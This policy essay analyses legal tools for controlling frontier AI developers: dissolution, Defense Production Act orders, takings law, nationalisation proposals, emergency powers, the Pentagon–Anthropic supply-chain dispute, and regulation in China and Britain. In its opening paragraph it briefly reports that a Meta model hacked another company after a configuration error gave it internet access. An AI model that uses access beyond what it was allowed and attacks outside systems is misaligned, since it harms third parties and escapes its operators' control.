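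The penalty could also hit several companies at once. Sanders's office justified the bill by citing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, which also reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. Under the bill, the ability to hack into computers is itself a precursor trait. If prosecutors took the bill literally, the companies best able to take over a dissolved developer's customers might face dissolution too. The government would then almost certainly back down, and the companies' managers would know that.

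### Whether severe penalties destroy companies

A court orders dissolution to end a company, but officials also worry about destroying one by accident, and they usually have Arthur Andersen in mind. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 employees in the United States. In March 2002 prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded documents about Enron, an energy company whose accounts were fraudulent. A jury convicted the firm in June.

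Andersen was fined only $500,000, but as a convicted firm it could not audit public companies, and it stopped doing so by the end of August. Many clients had already left. Little of the firm remained by 2005, when the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury too loose a definition of guilty intent.

Andersen may be an exception. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Gabriel Markoff (2013) used a database of corporate convictions to examine publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found none that had failed because of its conviction. Markoff concluded that prosecutors were wrong to let so many large companies avoid trial for fear of repeating Andersen's collapse.

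The study is good evidence that a conviction does not usually put a large company out of business. It is weaker evidence that prosecutors can safely convict any company, because they chose which companies to convict. If they offered settlements to the companies most likely to collapse, the ones they convicted would probably have survived anyway. The study also leaves out Andersen, which was convicted during the period it covers, because the firm was a private partnership and the study includes only public companies.

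Andersen was vulnerable to a conviction because its business depended on being trusted and on having official permission to do its work. Most frontier developers do not yet need a licence, and a bank that uses a model to write software may not care much if the model's developer is convicted of late reporting. A licensing scheme that barred convicted companies would make developers' position much more like Andersen's.

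Many young developers also spend more than they earn and depend on regular new investment. After a conviction, investors who feared a ban might refuse to provide the next round, and the company could run out of cash before its appeal was heard. Google, which can fund AI research from its advertising profits, would survive the same conviction quite easily. A prosecutor or judge choosing between a conviction and a settlement should therefore consider how the developer is funded, because a penalty that would only embarrass one company could force another to dissolve.

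## Nationalisation and temporary state control

If a dangerous developer is failing and no careful company will buy its models, the state could take over the models. It could also take over a healthy developer because officials no longer trust the owners or want to stop it from racing its rivals. No government appears to have done this to a frontier developer yet, but the idea has reached Congress.

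The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can be misleading. It can mean any of four arrangements, which differ greatly in cost and severity.

| Form | Owner | Who makes the decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | The state | Managers the state appoints | Northern Rock, from 2008 |
| Compulsory public shareholding | The state and private investors | A board on which the state has votes | Sanders's June 2026 bill |
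| Temporary control of management | Private investors | An official administrator | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 |
| Government direction | Private investors | The existing managers, under orders | British Steel, from 2025 |

Temporary state control sometimes lasts longer than planned. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac during the 2008 financial crisis and still had it in 2025.

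*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on American policy, uses the term for the many ways a government can control AI companies without owning them, and argues that this is the more realistic model for the United States. The Commerce Department's order on two Anthropic models, dated 12 June 2026 in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, fits that description because the government decided who could use the models but did not buy a share in the company.

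### Why a president needs Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman thought a stoppage would endanger the supply of weapons, so he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The order relied on the president's general powers under the Constitution and the law, not on a particular statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no such power. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers struck for 53 days.

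Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's wishes. Cases where Congress has been silent fall in between. Truman's seizure fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes, and decided against it in 1947.

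A president who seized a frontier developer today would probably be in much the same position. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A court could easily read the expiry as a refusal by Congress to let the president seize property.

jhallard (2026), in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, sets these questions aside. The writer, who used to work on the technical side of a frontier developer, assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can change the law. That is a reasonable assumption about a real emergency, when Congress can act within days. But an ordinary statute cannot remove the constitutional duty to pay the owners.

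The president does have some powers that don't require a new vote in Congress. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that export controls and emergency economic powers could stop a developer from moving its money or model weights abroad. These powers would keep the company within the government's reach while Congress decided what to do with it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

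The remaining powers of the Defense Production Act let the government direct private companies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use them against Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) used the dispute to work out how far these powers reach.

The best established of these powers lets the government make a company fill defence orders before any others, so an AI developer might have to serve the military first when computing power is short. The Pentagon uses this power regularly, including for software.

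The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, but has hardly used the allocation power since. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how to run a single national AI programme safely, raises the possibility that allocation could work like nationalisation without a change of owner. If officials assigned most of the country's AI chips to a government project, private developers would keep their companies but have few chips left for training.

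It is much less clear that the Act lets the government order something a company does not already make. The regulations normally allow firms to refuse such orders, and Rozenshtein thinks judges would be sceptical of a demand to retrain a model, since a retrained model looks like a new product. He was considering an order to remove safeguards, but the same objection would apply to an order to add them.

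These powers do not let officials replace a company's managers or take its shares. The Act is also unreliable as an emergency tool, because its main powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would postpone it by five years.

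Critics such as Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, already fault administrations of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Using the Act to take charge of AI companies would invite more of this criticism, and a statute written for the purpose would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

### When the government has to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". This is usually the market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The clause also covers temporary seizures. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to end a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court required the government to compensate one company for losses suffered under government control.

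A regulation can also count as a taking if it destroys enough value. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that the government must normally pay if a rule eliminates all economic use of a property. If some value remains, judges weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action looks like an ordinary seizure. In that case, the city had stopped a railway company from building a tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The company lost, partly because it could keep using the station as before.

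Suppose a year-long halt to training cuts a developer's value from $380 billion to $230 billion. Despite this loss, the company can still sell its existing models. If it raised most of its money after Congress had authorised such halts, its investors could hardly claim surprise. Since the government has also acquired nothing, it would probably win a lawsuit over the halt. Its case would be much weaker if it used the idle chips for its own project.

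Model weights probably count as trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. If officials copied a model and kept the copy secure, the developer would retain most of the model's value, but if they published it, the weights would no longer be secret. Musser notes that in a case about tobacco formulas, two judges agreed that forced publication was a taking but disagreed on whether the rule about total loss applies to trade secrets.

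Emergencies are an exception to the government's duty to compensate owners. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), oil companies sought payment for depots in Manila that the US Army had blown up before Japanese troops could capture them. The Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for the depots, though the army had already paid for the fuel it used. By the same reasoning, the government might owe nothing if it deleted a model that was about to cause a disaster, but it would have to pay if it took the model to run it.

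### Northern Rock and British Steel

A state can nationalise a company and pay its shareholders nothing, as Britain did with the mortgage bank Northern Rock. The bank ran short of money in 2007 and survived on billions of pounds in loans from the Bank of England and a government guarantee for its depositors. In February 2008 Parliament took three days to pass a law that let the Treasury take all the shares. An independent valuer set the compensation, but had to assume that the state had withdrawn its support. The bank was insolvent on that assumption, so the valuer valued the shares at zero.

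SRM Global, a hedge fund and one of the largest shareholders, challenged the assumption and lost in the Court of Appeal in 2009. Other shareholders lost at the European Court of Human Rights in *Grainger and Others v. United Kingdom* (2012). The judges accepted that shareholders had no right to value that existed only because of public support. If shareholders had been entitled to that value, investors in other banks would have had less reason to worry about risk.

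In 2008 the US government took nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that this was unlawful but awarded no damages, because without the loan the shareholders would have been left with nothing. An appeals court later dismissed the shareholders' claim.

A government could rely on these cases only if the developer could not survive on its own. They might apply to a developer that had run out of investors and needed public money to keep its servers guarded. They would not justify buying a healthy developer cheaply, and they would be awkward to cite if the regulator's own halt had caused the insolvency.

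Schneier's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes waiting for a collapse of this kind and then converting the companies into national laboratories under democratic control. Buying them then would be cheapest, but the takeover could come too late for safety, since a company short of money may cut spending on security long before it fails.

In 2025 Britain took control of a steelworks without taking ownership. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe and had stopped buying enough raw material to run them. A blast furnace that cools unexpectedly may never work again. Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, Saturday 12 April. It lets ministers order a steel company to keep its equipment running and, if the company refuses, send in officials to do so, by force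 if necessary. Disobeying an order can lead to two years in prison.

The government paid for coal, iron ore and wages at a plant that Jingye still owned. A government that copied the Act for AI should expect to pay similar costs, since a company will not want to fund spending it no longer controls.

An AI version would need different orders. Unlike a furnace that has gone cold, a paused training run can resume from its last checkpoint, so a government would rarely need to force training to continue. It might well need to keep security staff at work, the model weights under guard and an older model running for hospitals. A power to give such orders, and to send in officials if managers ignored them, would give a safety regulator most of what it could want from a takeover.

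### Emergency possession in the model bills

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included a power of this kind in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill it published in April 2024. According to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi, the president could declare an AI emergency and then authorise suspending permits, seizing model weights, restricting access to hardware and stopping frontier AI work in general. The emergency could last more than a year only if Congress agreed.

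Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* calls these powers "dictatorial". It quotes a clause that would let officials enforce an order by "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment". Officials could also destroy hardware and software. The magazine also objects that the head of the new agency could shut down the frontier industry for six months without the president. Green-Lowe (2024) replied for the center, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. Both could be right if approval extended an order to six months.

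thezvi dislikes emergency powers but defends including them. A president who believed that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would try to stop it whatever the law allowed, so it is better for Congress to set the terms beforehand. *Youngstown* supports this view, because a president acting under such a statute would be in Jackson's strongest category. The bill found no sponsor in Congress, but the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), its successor, kept emergency powers.

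The list in the 2024 bill treats guarding a data centre and destroying its chips alike. Guarding the building for a week is a modest interference that officials can reverse, but destroying the chips is permanent and would seldom be necessary if guards already controlled the building. A better draft would require separate evidence to justify destruction.

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set a fine of at least $1 million a day for unauthorised deployment. It would also have the Department of Energy test advanced models and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The department could only make proposals, and Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over anything.

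### Sanders's public shareholding

Sanders's tax bill goes much further. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026, would make each company issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of its shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

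The government would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes. A founder's share of the votes would therefore fall from 60 percent to 30 percent, for example. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the interests of other shareholders.

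With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block most decisions but would need at least one other shareholder to pass anything. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the announcement from the senator's office, describes a matching aim, saying the commission would "block decisions that hurt the American people". Under the bill, the government would gain full control only if a company underpaid the tax, in which case the company would have to raise the government's holding to 60 percent as a penalty.

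The bill would cover AI developers and companies in data centres, computing equipment and advanced robotics. Reason thinks this would include Tesla, Nvidia and Dell. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. Congress gave ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok, and that sale was a year late.

The courts could go either way on whether the government would have to pay. The bill has no compensation clause. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued before the text appeared that Sanders's plan would be an uncompensated taking. His lawyers could answer that Congress has a broad power to tax, and that companies would hand over newly created shares, not existing property. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court made the government pay for raisins it had required growers to set aside, and judges might treat half of a company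 much like half of a crop. If Sanders lost, the federal government would owe the $7 trillion at which his office values the shares, roughly what it spends in a year.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like the others, the bill lapses in January 2027.

### What a leading developer would cost

Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February. A fast-growing company's value can change a lot in ten months, so the table also shows the cost if a leading developer were worth $1 trillion.

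| What the government takes | At $380 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company, at market value | $380 billion | $1 trillion |
| The whole company, with a 30% premium for control | $494 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Half of the company | $190 billion | $500 billion |
| Control for 90 days, at 8% a year | $7.5 billion | $20 billion |

The premium allows for the amount buyers often pay above the market price to gain control. The last row treats temporary control as a rental and assumes that the state returns the company undamaged. If the takeover drove away the company's best researchers, the owners would also claim for that loss, which could be far larger than the rent.

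At the lower valuation of $380 billion, buying the company outright would cost about $1,100 for every person in the United States. If the government borrowed the money at 4.5 percent, the interest would be $17 billion a year. A rich country could afford this and would own something valuable in return. But one purchase would not give the government control of the other developers. Buying four companies at the same price would cost $1.5 trillion, and Google DeepMind is not for sale separately from Google.

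### The arguments over a takeover

The best argument for state ownership is that it could end the race between developers. A company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that does not, and fines and inspections do not change that. A single owner of every frontier project could slow them all at once. Belfield describes a gradual route, in which private developers join a partnership led by the United States and its allies. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models.

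Sanders's bill would not achieve this, even though it would put the government on every board. It forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates "the competitive conduct" of rival companies. An agreement among those companies to slow down would arguably break that rule. His office says the public must be able to slow AI down, so the drafters should add an exception for safety.

State ownership in one country also does not restrain developers in another. Officials running an American national project might feel even more pressure to outpace China than private companies do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, links centralisation with a government's wish for a decisive strategic advantage, and a government with that aim is unlikely to slow development.

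The other main argument is that some models may be too dangerous for any private company to hold. A state can guard weights with soldiers and intelligence officers, and Belfield expects a joint project to have better security than private firms. This is a strong reason to put a government in charge of security, but a weaker one to let it also choose the company's products and prices.

Opponents of a takeover rightly point out that the government can buy a company but cannot make its engineers stay. Most federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. The government could avoid the cap by owning the laboratory and hiring a contractor to run it, as it does at Los Alamos. Sanders's bill would also make it harder to pay staff in shares, because a company would have to issue a share to the Treasury for every new share it gave an employee, diluting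 existing investors twice as much. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that the bill would slow innovation, though people who want AI development to slow may not object to that.

A state that owns AI companies also has a reason to regulate them gently. Under Sanders's bill, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, which his office estimates at $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. If a long halt to training cut share prices by 20 percent, the payment would fall by about $200 per person, and officials deciding on the halt would know that every voter would notice. Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development, so if Congress passed both bills, the pause would wipe out much of the money promised from the fund.

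Concentration of power is harder to fix. A regulator may be able to halt a model, but an owner can also decide what it does. Belfield concedes that his partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. If the people running the remaining project misused it, there might be no comparable system elsewhere to help expose or resist them.

A government could get much of the benefit from a far smaller stake. In 2025 the Trump administration let a Japanese company buy US Steel on condition that the government received a "golden share", a single share with a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A golden share in a frontier developer could carry a veto over publishing the model weights, moving them abroad or starting a large training run without outside tests. It would cost little and give the government almost no financial interest in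 the company's success. Under the European necessity test, a government that wanted half of a developer for safety reasons would have to explain why a golden share was not enough.

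## Who holds the powers and what restrains them

An official who can halt a training run or veto a developer's plans can also use that power to win a contract dispute, protect a favoured company or punish a critic. How well a statute guards against this depends mostly on who decides, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and who can overturn it.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a named person should answer for every consequential decision about frontier AI, and it applies the same questions to regulators as to developers. A record written before the decision would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. It would also show whether a minister ordered a halt against the advice of technical staff, or refused one they had asked for.

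An official who expects to be blamed for a disaster may halt every doubtful training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers judge the decision on what the official knew at the time rather than on how it turned out. That is the right standard for a formal review, although legislators and newspapers will probably still judge by the outcome.

The body that gathers evidence can be separate from the one that acts on it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie proposes a British regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, with strict limits on what the two can share. Companies might otherwise stop confiding in the institute. But the limits could also keep the regulator from learning of a danger the institute's testers had found, so the law should make an exception for urgent threats.

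Longer suspensions should also require more evidence. A credible report might be enough to stop a model for two days, but officials who want to keep it off for a month should have independent test results.

### Whether the hearing comes before or after the order

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much of a hearing someone is due, and when. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Under the test, judges weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

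Some judges treat this as a rough comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a hearing before the order would cut the chance of a wrongful halt from *r*₀ to *r*₁, a wrongful halt would cost the developer *L*, and waiting for the hearing would add an expected harm of *D* to the public. The hearing should come first if

(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *L* > *D*.

In the earlier example, a 30-day halt wasted $144 million of chip time. If a prior hearing cuts the chance of a mistaken halt from 30 to 10 percent, it saves about $29 million on average. If the ten days needed to arrange the hearing add a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, waiting costs the public $100 million on average, so the regulator should act before the hearing. If the added chance is one in 10,000, waiting costs only $10 million on average, and the hearing should come first.

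If a hearing within five days after the order catches the same mistakes as a prior hearing would, a wrongful halt costs the developer $24 million instead of $144 million, and the prior hearing is worth only about $5 million. Acting before a hearing is then justified even at the lower risk. The developer's real losses would be larger than the cost of the idle chips, but the same reasoning applies.

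The Supreme Court approved this kind of arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Congress had required federal inspectors to stop a surface coal mine immediately if a violation created an imminent danger to the public, meaning harm that could reasonably be expected before the operator fixed the problem. Operators who asked for temporary relief had to get an answer within five days. The stop order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. Mining companies complained that officials had later overturned some orders, but the justices thought the reversals showed that the review procedure worked.

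Developers would have less protection under the AI Kill Switch Act, which treats official silence as a refusal and sets no expiry date.

Under California's November report, a shutdown order would take effect at once, but a company could contest other corrective orders before it had to comply. This protects developers from having to make expensive changes based on an official's first impression. But some mild orders are urgent, such as an instruction to cancel passwords that an AI agent has stolen. If only a shutdown takes effect immediately, officials who need to act quickly will choose it. It would be better to let any order take effect at once for two or three days if officials can show why it cannot wait.

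### Juries and presidential dismissals

American agencies may need a jury before imposing a fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had used an in-house judge to order George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, to pay $300,000 for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to a jury trial, because the penalty was meant to punish and the offence closely resembled fraud, which juries have tried for centuries.

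The majority in *Jarkesy* did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency fine employers without a jury trial for breaking new workplace safety rules. A developer fined for lying to customers about a model's safety could rely on *Jarkesy* quite confidently to demand a jury. One fined for failing to publish a safety framework would have a weaker claim, because eighteenth-century courts enforced no such duty.

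An agency would normally not need a jury to order a halt to training, because such an order is not a penalty. It might therefore be able to stop a $500 million training run in an afternoon but have to wait years to collect a $1 million fine. Officials frustrated by that delay could be tempted to use halts as punishment. A statute can reduce this temptation by requiring every halt to end once the danger has passed.

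Judicial review matters more because American regulators may have little independence from the president. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, and he alleged none of these. Lower courts ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the government asked it to overrule the 1935 decision protecting such commissioners.

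Commissioners have good reason to avoid angering the president if being dismissed can keep them out of office for months while the courts consider the case. Congress should therefore not rely only on protection against dismissal to keep an AI regulator independent. Most of the bills lack even that protection, since they give emergency powers to cabinet secretaries, whom the president can dismiss at will. Expiry dates, published reasons and quick access to a judge would still restrain a secretary following the president's orders.

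### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to exclude a frontier developer from much of its market because of a disagreement over a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the events in detail.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not think Claude was safe for either.

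On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Like the order against Bank Mellat, this told private businesses not to deal with one company. Anthropic estimated that the measures would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

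Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that the company had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The next morning he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

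Because Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Court | Law | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 |
| Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in late March. Defense One's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic ban, calling it illegal retaliation* (2026) reports that she found them arbitrary and thought the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair procedure.

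Lin's final ruling in August reached the same conclusions. The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for criticising it, and she found that Hegseth had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The law also defines a supply-chain risk as one of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she thought a supplier that openly disagreed about contract terms did not fit that definition. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

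Lin used the Mathews test to assess whether the procedure was fair. She accepted that national security could outweigh a company's interest in being heard first, but only if the matter was urgent. It was not, because the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to deploy it. A hearing would also have corrected Michael's mistaken fear that Anthropic could sabotage an operation. According to undisputed evidence, the company can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

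The appeals court in Washington deferred much more to the government, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war.

In September the same court upheld the designation. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In Judge Gregory Katsas's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic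 a supply chain risk*, 2026). The court also rejected the company's claims about free speech and fair procedure. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and ban its use in defence work, while Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

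### When officials use a power for something other than safety

The Pentagon had a real interest here. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that the military depends on. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but it doesn't justify stopping an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for its payroll.

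As Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out, the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His letter contained that finding, but the record before Lin described no alternatives the Pentagon had considered. A statute on AI should make officials list the milder measures they considered and explain why each would fail, because it is too easy for them simply to assert that none would work.

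Anthropic considered the disputed restrictions safety measures. On that view, the government used a security power to press a developer to remove safeguards. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes other American firms to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk.

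An official who could halt training would have far more leverage than Hegseth did. Anthropic could lose its military contracts and still sell to everyone else, but a developer under a halt order would fall behind all its rivals and might accept almost any contract to get the order lifted. The agency that orders halts should therefore not be one that buys AI, and the statute should forbid officials from using a halt as leverage in contract negotiations.

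How quickly a court acts also matters. Lin's final judgment came six months after the first announcements, long enough for a developer to lose many customers. Her temporary order came after only four weeks and probably did more to protect the company. The Washington court refused to issue a similar order, so a developer can't count on one, and a statute should set a deadline for a court's first decision.

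California has also tried to restrain federal officials. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Governor Newsom's 30 March order tells the state's chief information security officer to review new federal supply-chain designations. If a designation looks improper, state agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from the company. This gives a developer some income and public support, but California cannot replace the federal government as a customer.

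### Weak regulators and powerful companies

*A Narrow Path* relies on regulators being independent of politicians, which would be hard to achieve in China because Chinese agencies answer to the Communist Party. These agencies have sometimes switched from lenient to harsh enforcement when the leadership's priorities changed.

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within two weeks, and two days before Ant's shares were due to list, the Chinese authorities stopped what would have been the largest stock market launch in history. They had known for years about a sound reason to worry, which was that Ant arranged huge amounts of consumer lending while putting up little of its own money. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the launch. A regulator that depends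 on such decisions cannot reliably impose severe sanctions when the evidence calls for them, even though it has the power to do so.

Chinese regulators also tend to enforce rules in campaigns. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China ran a three-month campaign against misuse of AI and removed thousands of products. A campaign raises the chance of punishment while it lasts, but a company that plans ahead can wait until it ends. Steady enforcement at a lower level would probably deter more violations.

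Local officials can obstruct enforcement even when the central government is serious about it. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their factories. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. AI companies and data centres also bring provinces jobs and prestige. Officials in Anhui, home of the speech recognition company iFlytek, or in Guizhou, which has many data centres, would have similar reasons to warn a company before an inspection or soften the findings.

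Fully independent regulators are unrealistic in China, so a treaty could aim for competence and outside verification instead. China's civil nuclear regulators sit within ministries that the Party leads, but they have a good reputation, and international inspectors work alongside them. A treaty body could also offer local authorities equipment and training, so that it could observe them without accusing anyone. The Party committees inside Chinese companies could report violations if the leadership told them to.

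The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging. As a recognised nuclear-armed state, China chooses which civil sites to open to international inspectors, whereas inspectors under an AI treaty would need access to the most sensitive data centres. Stronger central control also would not help if the central government wanted to build the forbidden system itself. To keep China in the treaty, other countries could offer it advanced chips and a share in the benefits of safe AI. The chips would become less attractive as China learned to make its own, so the treaty would need other incentives from the start.

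These weaknesses also exist outside China. American states use tax breaks to compete for data centres, and President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law that Congress had passed.

### Britain's clause on foreign developers

For most governments, the problem is that the developers they want to regulate are abroad. In October 2026 the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that the clause would let the government inspect these companies, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refused.

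The clause would reach developers through their British customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier. This is sensible, since a fault in the model could affect the electricity supply. But the clause could also apply to a developer that had published its weights and did not know a British energy company was using them. Officials should at least have to notify such a developer, and give it time to respond, before penalising it.

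Smith objects that the government added such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament roughly one day to examine them. The objection is strong because the clause gives officials wide discretion, which is best limited before they start using it.

If a foreign developer refused to cooperate, Britain could fine it, but might struggle to collect the money if the developer had no British assets. Britain could also forbid British companies to use the model. That would be much more effective, but it would hurt the energy companies that the bill is meant to protect. The government would need to show that those companies could switch to another model safely.

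Developers might also release fewer models in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher EU figure is consistent with stricter rules causing delay, but companies also hold back products for commercial reasons. Even a short delay could matter for cybersecurity, because attackers abroad might already be using the newer model.

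Ritchie accepts that some dangers cross borders. If someone uses an American model to create a virus, a British ban on the model will not keep the virus out. A ban works much better against a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children, because the harm happens where people use the product. Ritchie also argues that the power to refuse a model would give Britain more influence over developers. That is plausible, though a country with no leading developer of its own would lose a lot by refusing the best models.

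### Relocation and evasion

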